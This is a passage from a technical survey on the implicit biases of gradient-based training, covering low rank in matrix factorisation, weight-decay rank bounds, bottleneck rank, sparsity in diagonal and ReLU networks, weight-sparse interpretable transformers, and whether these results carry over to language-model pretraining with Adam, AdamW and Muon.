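This is the matrix form of a² = b². It means that neighbouring layers have the same singular values, and that the output directions of one layer line up with the input directions of the next. As with two numbers, gradient flow preserves the balance, and weights that start near zero nearly satisfy it. In a two-layer network, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁, both W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ change at the rate −(W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂), so their difference stays constant.

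In a balanced network, each singular value σ of the product is a chain of N equal factors s = σ^(1/N). Let p be the pull on that direction, the rate at which the loss falls as σ grows. Each factor then changes at the rate p·s^(N−1), and the product rule gives

dσ/dt = N p σ^(2−2/N)

Arora and colleagues prove this equation for matrices, with p = −uᵀGv for the singular vectors u and v. With one layer, the exponent is 0, so the speed does not depend on σ. With two layers, the speed is proportional to σ, so a singular value that starts small grows exponentially.

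Suppose the target matrix has singular values 4 and 1, every entry is known, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Then p is the remaining gap, 4 − σ or 1 − σ. If a two-layer network starts with both singular values at 10⁻⁶ and its singular vectors aligned with the target's, the larger singular value reaches half its target at about t = 1.9 and the smaller at about t = 6.9. At t = 3 the singular values are 3.999 and 0.0004, so the network is close to rank one for a while. The singular values grow in separate steps like this only if they start small. If both start at 0.1, the smaller has already reached 0.22 when the larger reaches 2.

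Adding layers widens the gap between large and small singular values. Suppose the loss pushes one singular value up half as strongly as another, and both start at 10⁻⁶. When the larger value reaches 1, the smaller is about 0.5 with one layer, 0.001 with two and 0.000008 with three. With three or more layers, the smaller value stays below a fixed limit however large the other grows. Arora and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained factorised models on 2,000 entries of a random 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, and on 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens collection. Singular values stayed near zero and then rose quickly, with a sharper transition in the deeper models.

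### Nuclear norm or rank?

Both experiments are cases of matrix completion, in which a model sees some entries of a matrix and must fill in the rest. Each known entry is a training example. Take the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, x), where x is unknown. For any 2 × 2 matrix, the square of the nuclear norm equals the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. Here that is

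3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

which has its minimum of 4 at x = 1. This is also the only value that makes the rank one. (The L2 norm of the matrix would choose x = 0, and so would gradient descent on the entries themselves from zero, because x receives no gradient.) A bias towards small nuclear norm and a bias towards low rank thus predict the same answer, and this problem cannot tell them apart.

The early evidence had the same limitation. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) reconstructed 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, using factors large enough to express any rank. Starting near zero and taking small steps, gradient descent recovered the matrices well and came close to the least possible nuclear norm. They conjectured that it reaches exactly the least nuclear norm in the limit as the steps and starting weights shrink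 to zero. They proved this for symmetric measurement matrices that commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result. These matrices share their eigenvectors, so the problem splits into one number per eigenvector, and the nuclear norm becomes an L1 norm, as in a diagonal network. The measurement matrices in a completion problem generally do not commute.

Arora and colleagues extended the proof to any depth. In their experiments with few known entries, factorisations of three or four layers recovered low-rank matrices better than those of two, although the extended result would suggest that depth makes no difference if it held in general. They also compared the trained models with the solution of least nuclear norm on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. The solutions agreed when many entries were known, but with few known entries the trained models had a higher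 nuclear norm and a lower effective rank, and both differences were larger with three layers than with two. Arora and colleagues found a similar gap in the 2017 plots wherever measurements were scarce, and conjectured that no single norm could explain the bias in every problem.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) settled the question with a matrix completion problem in which minimizing the norm conflicts with minimizing the rank. The matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the unknown entry. Its determinant is −1 for every x, so its rank is always 2, but its two singular values are very unequal when |x| is large. Effective rank measures this on a continuous scale. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, treated as probabilities after dividing by their sum. It equals 2 when the singular values are equal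 and approaches 1 when one dominates.

| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.618 and 0.618 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.099 and 0.099 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Minimizing the nuclear norm or the L2 norm gives x = 0, and minimizing any other norm keeps x bounded. But lowering the effective rank requires x to go to infinity.

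Which of these happens depends on the sign of the determinant at the start. In the growth equation, the speed of a singular value falls to zero at least in proportion to its size, so no singular value reaches zero in finite time. The determinant of the product therefore never changes sign. Suppose it starts positive. At any later time the product has the entries x, w₁₂, w₂₁ and w₂₂, and

x·w₂₂ > w₁₂·w₂₁

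As the loss falls, w₁₂ and w₂₁ approach 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so |x| must grow without limit, while the effective rank tends to one. When the loss reaches 0.00005, each known entry is within 0.01 of its correct value, and |x| is at least 98.

A random start drawn symmetrically around zero has a positive determinant with probability one half. The theorem does not cover the other half of the starts, and shrinking a start does not change the sign of its determinant. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss goes to zero covers only two layers that start at a multiple of the identity, but in their experiments the loss also went to zero for deeper and randomly initialised networks.

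Minimizing the nuclear norm and minimizing the rank can also conflict when the lowest-rank solution is finite. If the last entry is 0.01 instead of 0, the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.01, while a positive determinant requires x to exceed 100, the value at which the rank is exactly one. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give a 4 × 4 completion with the same conflict. One solution has rank two and a nuclear norm of 400, another has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002, and gradient flow from an infinitesimal initialization converges to the second.

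Weight decay limits the growth of x but does not bring it back to 0. When two layers start at a small multiple of the identity and the penalty has λ = 0.001, the determinant still cannot change sign, and training approaches a rank-one matrix with x ≈ 9.9, where loss and penalty total about 0.015. A matrix with x = 0 would lower the total to about 0.002, but its determinant is negative, so training cannot reach it.

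Low norm and low rank are therefore separate outcomes, so evidence for one cannot be used as evidence for the other in the first step of the argument. Razin and Cohen propose that gradient descent is better described as minimising rank than as minimising norm, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) repeats that proposal. This description is still approximate, because finding the lowest possible rank is computationally hard in the worst case, whereas gradient descent greedily adds one direction at a time and stops when it fits the data.

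### Low-rank gradients and forgetting

Nonlinear networks have no single product matrix, so researchers look at the rank of each layer. One argument relies on almost no assumptions about the network or the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of training examples. For a single example, the gradient with respect to a fully connected layer's weights is δhᵀ, where h is the layer's input and δ is the error signal from the layers above. This gradient is a column times a row, so its rank is at most one. The average over a batch of B examples therefore has rank at most B.

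Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, combine this with weight decay. Going back n steps, with Gⱼ for the batch gradient j steps ago, the current weights are

W = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ W_old − η Σ (1 − ηλ)^(j−1) Gⱼ, with the sum running from j = 1 to n

The sum has rank at most nB, and the old weights fade exponentially. Once the norm of the layer has settled, its weights lie within a fraction ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

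B log(2/ε)/(ηλ)

For a convolutional layer, the bound is multiplied by the number of image patches to which the layer applies its filter. The layer's width, the data and the starting weights do not appear in the bound.

The bound is loose. Galanti and colleagues trained a network with layers 10,000 neurons wide on CIFAR-10, with batches of 6, η = 0.1 and, in the notation used here, λ = 0.016. For ε = 0.3, the formula gives a rank of about 7,100. This is below the width, but an approximation with an error of 30% of the norm can miss a lot of structure. With a batch of 128 and λ = 0.001, and the same ε and η, the formula would give 2.4 million, which is far above the width and so doesn't limit the rank.

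The formula does predict the direction of each effect. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and measured rank as the number of singular values above a thousandth of the largest. They varied the step size at λ = 0.001, the decay at a step size of 1.5, and the batch size at step sizes of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. Smaller batches, larger steps and stronger decay all lowered the average rank, and without decay the batch size had little effect on it. Fully connected networks and a vision transformer behaved similarly.

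The measured rank depends on the threshold, though. In each layer the singular values split into a group of large values and a group of small ones, and the number in each group was roughly the same for every batch size. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small ones smaller. Some of the measured fall in rank must therefore come from small values dropping below the threshold, without any change in the number of dominant directions. The fall in rank was also only weakly linked to performance on new data, an effect Galanti and colleagues call marginal.

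Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, obtain a much sharper bound for two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss. Suppose training has reached a point where the gradient, decay included, is zero on every possible batch of size B. Two batches that differ in a single example then give the same average, so every example must contribute the same gradient g. The condition becomes g + λW = 0, and since g has rank one, so does the first layer W. If the batch gradients are only smaller than some ε, the layer lies within 2Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix. (The bound is rank two when the strength of the decay varies with the data.)

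The premise is more restrictive than it looks. In the first layer, h is the training input, so two examples whose inputs point in different directions can have equal gradients only if both gradients are zero, in which case W is zero too. Similarly, in the approximate version, if two training inputs are at right angles, small batch gradients force the layer to lie within a few multiples of Bε/λ of the zero matrix, so closeness to a rank-one matrix adds little. Chen and colleagues report that the batch gradients in their experiments were small and that the low-rank bias did not appear without weight decay. Their observations may well hold more widely than the theorem meant to explain them.

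In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) measured ranks over a wider range of tasks: a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, an image generator on MNIST, a speech recogniser on LibriSpeech and a transformer language model on Wikitext-103. The training settings came mostly from the literature, and the effective rank of nearly every weight matrix fell during training. Yunis then varied the weight decay coefficient, using 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for the convolutional network and 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 for the other three, which used a different optimiser. More decay gave lower effective rank, until the decay was strong enough to shrink all the weights towards zero.

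To test whether small singular values matter, Yunis deleted the smaller half of the singular values in every matrix except the last layer's. The networks performed almost as well as before, without retraining. In a control experiment with random labels, the middle layers ended with a higher effective rank than with the true labels. Galanti and colleagues' bound is the same for both sets of labels, so the data must influence rank in a way their argument leaves out.

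The mechanism from deep linear networks does not carry over intact either. Yunis looked for the alignment between neighbouring layers that balancedness implies. It was absent at the start of training, appeared weakly in the top few directions, and then mostly faded. Large singular values grew fastest, as in the linear theory, but the theory's explanation assumes a condition that these networks do not meet.

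### Bottleneck rank

A nonlinear function can also have a rank, called its bottleneck rank. This is the smallest k for which one piecewise linear function can reduce the input to k numbers and another can compute the output from them. (ReLU networks are piecewise linear functions.) A function that depends only on a photograph's average brightness has bottleneck rank 1, however complicated the dependence.

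Jacot's work connects this number to weight decay. Among very deep networks that compute a function of bottleneck rank k, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights uses its first few layers to compute the k numbers and its last few to produce the output, while the layers in between only copy the k numbers. Copying them takes k singular values equal to 1, which adds k to the sum of squares at each layer, so the total for L layers is about kL. Jacot also proves a converse that does not require the exact minimum. If the total is at most kL plus a constant, and the function responds to k independent directions near some input, then most layers are close to matrices with k singular values of 1 and the rest 0. The sum of the squared deviations over all layers stays below a limit that does not grow with L. If that limit is 5 and the network has 100 layers, at least 90 of them have a squared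 deviation of 0.5 or less.

Minimising this rank alone would give a poor function, because a network can fit any finite dataset with bottleneck rank 1. It can send the training inputs to separate points on a line and read the outputs off the line, but the resulting function swings wildly between the training points. Jacot never saw training reach such a fit. On a synthetic task with a true rank of 2, deeper networks settled at lower ranks until, beyond 25 layers, training collapsed to zero weights. More often, training failed by settling at too high a rank. The quantity being minimised also includes a term that penalises steep functions, and Jacot suggests that this term, together with large step sizes, keeps training away from the rank-1 fits.

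ResNets and transformers seem to escape this argument. Each of their blocks adds its output to its input, so a block of zeros copies everything at no cost. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, shows that a preference for low rank can nevertheless enter through the matrices at the two ends, which carry the input into the network and the output out of it. These can be small if the blocks in between amplify the signal, and amplifying each additional direction has its own cost. For an infinitely deep linear ResNet with two matrices per block, a singular value σ of the whole map costs

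σ if σ ≤ c, and c(1 + log(σ/c)) if σ > c

where c is the strength of the penalty on the blocks relative to the penalty on the end matrices. For large c, the total is the nuclear norm. As c tends to zero, every non-zero singular value costs nearly the same and the total becomes proportional to rank. In that limit the bias extends to nonlinear ResNets, whose cost lies between the bottleneck rank and a related lower count.

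Ordinary weight decay penalises all the matrices equally, which corresponds to c = 1. The penalty is then 2 for singular values of 1 and 1, and 2.6 for 5 and 0, so it is still lower for the rank-two matrix. With c = 0.001 the penalties are 0.016 and 0.010, so it is lower for the rank-one matrix. Whether ResNets have a strong bias towards low rank therefore depends on how the penalty is divided among the layers.

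### Reading a low-rank matrix

Low rank reduces the amount there is to read. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but matrices of that size and rank 10 have only 19,900 degrees of freedom. The singular vectors identify the ten-dimensional space of inputs that can affect the output and the ten-dimensional space that contains the outputs. Yunis suggests that when each matrix has only a few such directions, researchers may be able to extend the detailed analyses that have worked on small arithmetic networks to more complex tasks. (Whether the weight matrices of large language models are of low enough rank for this is a separate question.)

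Knowing the space does not identify which directions in it are features. Suppose a layer writes two features into its output, one along f₁ = (1, 0) and the other along f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that these are the columns of its matrix. The singular vectors on the output side point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, with singular values of about 1.26 and 0.63, and neither points along a feature. No pair of singular vectors could match both features, because singular vectors are always at right angles and these features are not. If the features were at right angles and equally strong, the singular values would be equal, and any two directions at right angles in the space would be valid singular vectors.

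One of Jacot's experiments shows the same limit in a trained network. The network was trained to predict, from a small model's starting weights, how that model's loss would change over its next steps of gradient descent. Because of a rotational symmetry, two summary numbers determine the answer almost completely. The network, which had 25 layers of 200 neurons, learned this structure. Its middle layers had two large singular values, and its hidden representation was practically two-dimensional. The two hidden coordinates matched the summary numbers only up to an invertible transformation. Jacot recognised them because the small model's paths did not cross when plotted in those coordinates. This test requires knowing beforehand how the summary numbers evolve.

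## Sparsity

A matrix can have low rank without having any zero entries, so the results on rank don't show whether training produces zeros. Theory predicts zeros under some conditions among products of weights and among neurons, but experimenters have had to impose them to get them reliably among single weights or activations.

### Small and large starting weights

The cleanest theory concerns the diagonal linear networks described earlier. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out exactly which fit such a network reaches. Their version computes f(x) = Σ βᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient is a difference of two squares:

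βᵢ = pᵢ² − nᵢ²

Every weight starts at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Under gradient flow, pᵢ changes at the rate −2gᵢpᵢ and nᵢ at the rate 2gᵢnᵢ, so both change exponentially and their product stays at α². Writing sᵢ for −4 times the accumulated gᵢ, we get pᵢ² = α²e^(sᵢ) and nᵢ² = α²e^(−sᵢ), and therefore

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(sᵢ)

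With squared loss, each gᵢ is a weighted sum of the ith coordinates of the training inputs, so the vector s is a combination of training inputs. That is the condition for a constrained minimum. If a convex function Q has the derivative arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) in each coordinate, then its gradient at the end of training is s, and the trained coefficients minimise Q among all exact fits. Integrating gives

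Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, and for large z it grows roughly like |z| log|z|. When α is large, every βᵢ/α² is small, so Q is proportional to the squared L2 norm. When α is tiny, the factor log(1/α²) dominates and is the same for every coefficient, so Q is nearly proportional to the L1 norm.

The earlier regression example, with input (3, 4) and target 10, shows the transition. The fit (u, v) satisfies 3u + 4v = 10, with u = 2α² sinh(3ν) and v = 2α² sinh(4ν) for some number ν.

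| α | Fit (u, v) | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.20, 1.60) | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| 1 | (1.17, 1.62) | 2.79 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | (0.55, 2.09) | 2.64 | 2.16 |
| 0.01 | (0.19, 2.36) | 2.55 | 2.36 |
| 0.001 | (0.06, 2.45) | 2.52 | 2.45 |
| limit as α → 0 | (0, 2.5) | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The coefficients u and v grow exponentially, at rates in the ratio 3 to 4. If v has to grow a millionfold from its starting scale to fit the data, u grows only about 32,000-fold (a million to the power ¾) in the same time. With a smaller starting scale, v must grow by a larger factor, so u ends up smaller relative to v.

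However, u shrinks slowly as α decreases. For small α, it is about 2√α, so bringing it down to 0.001 takes α ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the input were (3.9, 4), u would shrink only like α^0.05, and no practical initialisation would remove it. Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that a polynomially large initialisation is enough to approximate the L2 solution, but approximating the L1 solution can require an exponentially small one. Starting so close to zero also slows training, because the gradient there is nearly zero. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard initialisation was right at the edge of the large-initialisation regime.

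Greater depth helps considerably. With three factors per coefficient, βᵢ = pᵢ³ − nᵢ³, starting at α = 0.01 already brings u down to about 0.00006. The limit for small α is still the L1 solution at every depth, whereas weight decay on k factors penalises |βᵢ|^(2/k). In an ordinary linear model, gradient flow reaches the exact fit nearest to the starting weights. Here the two differ, and the nearest fit approaches the L1 solution much faster than gradient flow does as α shrinks.

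The difference matters when only a few inputs are relevant. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but if r of d coordinates affect the target and the data are random, the L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to predict well, while the L2 solution needs on the order of d.

A minimal L1 norm does not guarantee zeros. For the single example (1, 1) with target 2, every non-negative fit, including (2, 0) and (1, 1), has the minimum L1 norm, 2. Gradient flow updates the two coordinates identically, so it ends at (1, 1) for every α.

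### Step size and noise

Real training takes finite steps, and in the diagonal network we can see what they change. One step multiplies pᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and nᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, so

pᵢnᵢ ← (1 − 4η²gᵢ²) pᵢnᵢ

Gradient flow keeps this product at α². Finite steps shrink it, as if training had started from smaller weights. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* shows that, for any number of layers, gradient descent with steps below a stated bound converges to the same point as gradient flow from a perturbed start. The size of the perturbation is at most proportional to the largest step. Earlier work on deep networks of this kind needed exponentially small steps.

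Uneven shrinkage of the effective start can make the solution less sparse, even though a smaller start might seem to favour sparsity. In the example with α = 0.1, gradient descent with step size 0.005 ends at about (0.62, 2.04), which is less sparse than the (0.55, 2.09) of gradient flow. The second coordinate has the larger gradient, so its effective start shrinks more, which holds back the coefficient that a sparse solution would use.

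Noise from small batches extends the shrinkage to more coordinates. Suppose a coordinate's gradient is 10 on half of the batches and −10 on the other half. The full-batch gradient is zero, so full-batch training leaves pᵢnᵢ unchanged. Stochastic gradient descent with η = 0.005 multiplies it by 0.99 at every step, so it falls to 37% of its starting value after a hundred steps. Noise can therefore favour sparsity by lowering the effective start of coordinates that the solution does not need. The stochastic theorem, stated for coefficients that cannot be negative, has the same form as the deterministic one. It bounds the perturbation but does not show that noise always makes the solution sparser. Not every kind of randomness works this way. Rudoler and colleagues estimated the penalty implied by dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They characterised it in deep networks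 as an L2 effect, and L2 penalties do not create zeros.

### Weight decay on neurons

In a two-layer ReLU network, f(x) = Σ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x), the units that can vanish are whole neurons. Multiplying wⱼ by c > 0 and dividing vⱼ by c leaves the function unchanged. By the inequality for a² + b², the smallest value of ½(‖wⱼ‖² + vⱼ²) over all such c is |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖. Call aⱼ = vⱼ‖wⱼ‖ the strength of neuron j. Once the layers are balanced, weight decay amounts to the penalty

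λ Σ |aⱼ|

which is an L1 norm over neurons.

The training dynamics show how it removes them. Let π be the rate at which the loss falls as a neuron's strength a grows. For a balanced neuron with positive strength, the product rule gives

da/dt = 2a(π − λ)

If the pull π stays below λ, the neuron decays exponentially to zero. Otherwise, it grows until π drops to λ. By contrast, a single weight w in a linear model changes at the rate π − λw, so under a constant pull it settles at π/λ, which is nonzero however weak the pull.

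There is always a minimiser with no more active neurons than training examples. Each neuron direction contributes a list of n outputs, one per training example, scaled by the neuron's strength. If more than n neurons are active, their lists must be linearly dependent, so we can adjust the strengths along some line without changing any output on the training data. The penalty changes linearly along that line until some strength reaches zero. At a minimum the slope must be zero, or moving one way along the line would lower the penalty. So we can move along the line until a neuron disappears, without changing the penalty, and repeat until at most n remain, though this bound is too loose to exclude anything when there are a billion training examples.

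The argument also shows why other minimisers may use many neurons. Take a network with one input, and with biases that weight decay does not penalise, so that each neuron is a ramp that starts at a point of its choosing. Woodworth and colleagues cite a result that infinitesimal weight decay then minimises ∫|f″(x)|dx, the total change in the function's slope. Suppose that the data are the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). All of these fit:

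- one neuron, 2 ReLU(x − 1.5);
- two neurons, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2);
- a hundred neurons of strength 0.02, with starting points spread symmetrically around 1.5 between 1 and 2.

In each case the slope rises from 0 to 2, and the penalty is 2λ, the lowest possible. The functions differ only between x = 1 and x = 2, where there are no data. If the data zigzag instead, as (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 1) do, the function that joins the points with straight lines is the only one with the least slope change on the range of the data.

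With squared loss there is a general test for the strengths. The errors left on the training data are the same at every minimiser, and a neuron direction can take part only if its list of outputs has an inner product of exactly λ or −λ with those errors. If the lists of all the directions that reach this value are linearly independent, the strengths are unique. (These statements concern the global minimum, which gradient descent need not find. The earlier example of a silent neuron applies here too.)

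The penalty encourages sparsity across neurons, but not among a neuron's incoming weights. It depends on those weights only through their length, so it treats (5, 0) and (3, 4) the same because both have length 5. As in the maximum-margin limit, a surviving neuron's incoming weights are a mixture of training inputs, and an entry is zero only where the inputs cancel or are all zero.

### Sparse in which coordinates?

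Rotating the axes can change how sparse the weights are, but not their rank or L2 norm. For example, the vector (0, 2.5) has one non-zero entry and an L1 norm of 2.5. After we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector has two entries of magnitude 1.77 and an L1 norm of 3.54.

Rotating the input axes changes which function training selects under an L1 bias. For example, if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before giving the input (3, 4) to a diagonal network, the input becomes about (4.95, 0.71). The L1-minimal fit then puts all its weight on the first new coordinate. In the original coordinates, that fit is about (1.43, 1.43), instead of the (0, 2.5) found without rotation. The L2-minimal fit is (1.2, 1.6) either way. An L1 bias therefore helps only if the problem is sparse in the coordinates the architecture provides.

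In a network with nonlinearities, some coordinates are special because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that was not trained to be sparse. They looked for the smallest circuit, or set of components, with which the model could still match verbs to subjects, as in "the parents are". An MLP block, the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, computes neuron activations and then mixes them through a second matrix. The circuit was about 100 times smaller when they used the activations as components than when they used the mixed outputs. With a better way of ranking components, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, which is as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to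 re-express activations as a few active features.

So ordinary training leaves some sparsity in the neuron coordinates, most of which is not visible from the mixed outputs alone. But the count includes only neurons that matter for one simple behaviour. Those neurons may also affect other behaviours, and the weights feeding them may contain no zeros.

### Forcing the weights to zero

Under the dynamics above, a weight with a weak pull becomes small but stays in use, so one should not expect individual weights to be zero. To get zeros, OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* had to impose them during training. It trained small transformers on Python code with the usual optimiser, including weight decay, but after every update it kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. At first all weights could be non-zero. The limit then tightened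 over roughly the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. The paper also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero.

To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model, freezing every deleted part at its average activation and requiring the remaining circuit to reach a target loss. The 16-fold reduction mentioned earlier compares circuit size with that of a dense model of similar loss, where size is the number of edges, the non-zero weights that connect the remaining parts.

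The circuit for quotation marks has 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, a second detects which kind it is, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. These parts have only 41 edges in the whole model, so someone might be able to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. The circuit that counts nested brackets is less tidy, and its main parts have 283 edges. Because it averages over the preceding text, the researchers predicted that a very long list would make the model miscount. It did, and similarly capable dense models failed in the same way.

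Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, give a reason to treat circuit comparisons with some care. They trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to choose steps in simple logical proofs, with 0% to 90% of the weights forced to zero. The dense model and the 75% sparse one seemed to rely on largely the same attention heads, but the overlap dropped sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random. The OpenAI comparison applied one procedure to both kinds of model, which makes the ratio more trustworthy than the identity of any particular circuit.

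Sparse weights are also only partly readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes an automatic test of single weights. The test deletes one non-zero weight, finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A weight passes only if its rule holds up on new text. On the strictest version of the test, 15% of the non-zero weights passed in one of the OpenAI models and 9.6% in a second sparse model. Only 1.5% passed in a dense model with the second model's architecture, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

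Sparse models made by forcing weights to zero need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense matrices. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls such models unlikely to reach frontier capabilities, and reports trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists both problems as unsolved.

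The drop in ability is the stronger evidence for the first step of the argument. With the total number of weights fixed, making the model sparser raised its loss. Ordinary training lowers the loss and does not reward weights for being exactly zero, so it will use the weights that the sparsity constraint would remove. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both ability and interpretability, which shows that good sparse solutions exist in larger networks, but weight decay at its usual strength does not find them on its own.

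This evidence concerns zeros in the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A dense matrix could still be sparse in rotated coordinates, just as (1.77, 1.77) can be rotated to (2.5, 0). The OpenAI researchers took a first step towards checking this by training a sparse model together with maps that translate between its activations and an existing dense model's. When they changed one interpretable channel in the sparse model, such as the one for the type of quotation mark, and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model's predictions shifted in the expected direction. The effect was weaker in a second task.

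### Few active neurons at a time

Activations can be sparse even if no weight is zero. Part of this sparsity comes from the architecture, since a ReLU outputs zero for about half of its inputs at a typical random initialization. Sparse weights add to it. In the OpenAI models, activations became more concentrated in a few large values as the weights became sparser.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, imposed sparsity directly. They trained five-layer language models on short children's stories and kept only the values of the K most active neurons in each MLP block. In their main model, K was 8 out of 8,192. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe the texts that activate it most, then use only that description to predict which new examples would activate it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

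| Model | Neurons per block | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |

The penalty was much smaller than for sparse weights. According to the formula Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to reach the same loss, at least at this small scale.

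The dense model of equal width had as many neurons available for separate concepts, but ordinary training mostly did not separate the concepts. Having too few neurons can make the mixing worse, however. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block to reproduce the outputs of a sparse one, each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 of the sparse neurons. This overlapping storage is known as superposition.

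## Whether these biases act in large language models

Most of the results so far describe linear models, small networks or limits that training never reaches. Hardly any of the theorems' conditions hold in pretraining, where a language model acquires most of its abilities. During pretraining, the model goes through a very large body of text, usually about once, and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

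| Condition | Results that need it | Language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets every training example right | Maximum margin | Impossible, since one context can precede different tokens |
| Training lasts until the weights settle | Minimum norm, maximum margin, rank bounds from weight decay | About one pass over the data |
| Very small starting weights | Singular values that grow one at a time, sparse products | Random weights of ordinary size |
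| Plain gradient descent | L2 norms, balance between layers | Adam, AdamW or Muon |
| Homogeneous layers | Margins of deep networks | Normalisation, skip connections, learned gains |

The first condition fails because every document starts from an empty context, and no network can rank two different first words highest in the same context, so the smallest margin over the training set is never positive. Losses also stay far from zero. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-weight version of the open model OLMo-2 on 140 tokens per weight. Its loss on held-out text was 2.61, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the correct token.

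The minimum-norm results also rely on weight decay to remove what is left of the starting weights. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a GPT-2 model of 124 million weights for 50,000 steps, while the step size fell from 0.0006 to 0.00006. With a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, the shrinkage factors of all the steps multiply to about 0.19, so the final weights are the accumulated updates plus about 19% of the starting weights. With λ = 0.3, only 0.7% of the starting weights would remain.

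### The optimiser changes the norm

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient, and moves the weight by ηm/√v. When the gradient is steady, m/√v is 1 or −1, so every weight moves equally far, however small its gradient. AdamW adds weight decay as a separate operation:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηm/√v

AdamW does not divide the decay term by √v, so it is not gradient descent on the loss plus a squared penalty. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It takes the singular value decomposition USVᵀ of the averaged gradient and moves the matrix by ηUVᵀ, so the step is the same size in every singular direction.

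Gradient descent, Adam and Muon each lower the loss as fast as possible for a step of fixed size, but the measure of size differs. Gradient descent uses the L2 norm of the step, Adam (approximately) uses the largest change in any single weight, and Muon uses the largest singular value of the change to a weight matrix.

In the regression example with input (3, 4) and target 10, gradient descent from zero reaches (1.2, 1.6), whereas equal steps in both coordinates reach (1.43, 1.43), the exact fit with the smallest maximum weight. In the earlier example of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, x), where x is unknown, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm has x = 1 and rank one. If we instead train the entries directly from zero with Muon, using very small steps and no momentum, x always equals minus the upper-left entry and so ends at −1. Both singular values are then √2, the lowest possible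 value for the larger one, and this fit is the furthest from rank one.

Gronich and Vardi prove a general result for classification into two classes with a loss such as the logistic. It has several further conditions:

- the network is homogeneous of degree k and smooth in its weights, which allows squared ReLUs but not ordinary ones;
- the steps are infinitely small, and the learning rate η(t) has an infinite total but falls faster than t^(1/k − 1) (for Adam, it must also never rise);
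- the weights stay away from zero, and their direction converges to one with a positive margin;
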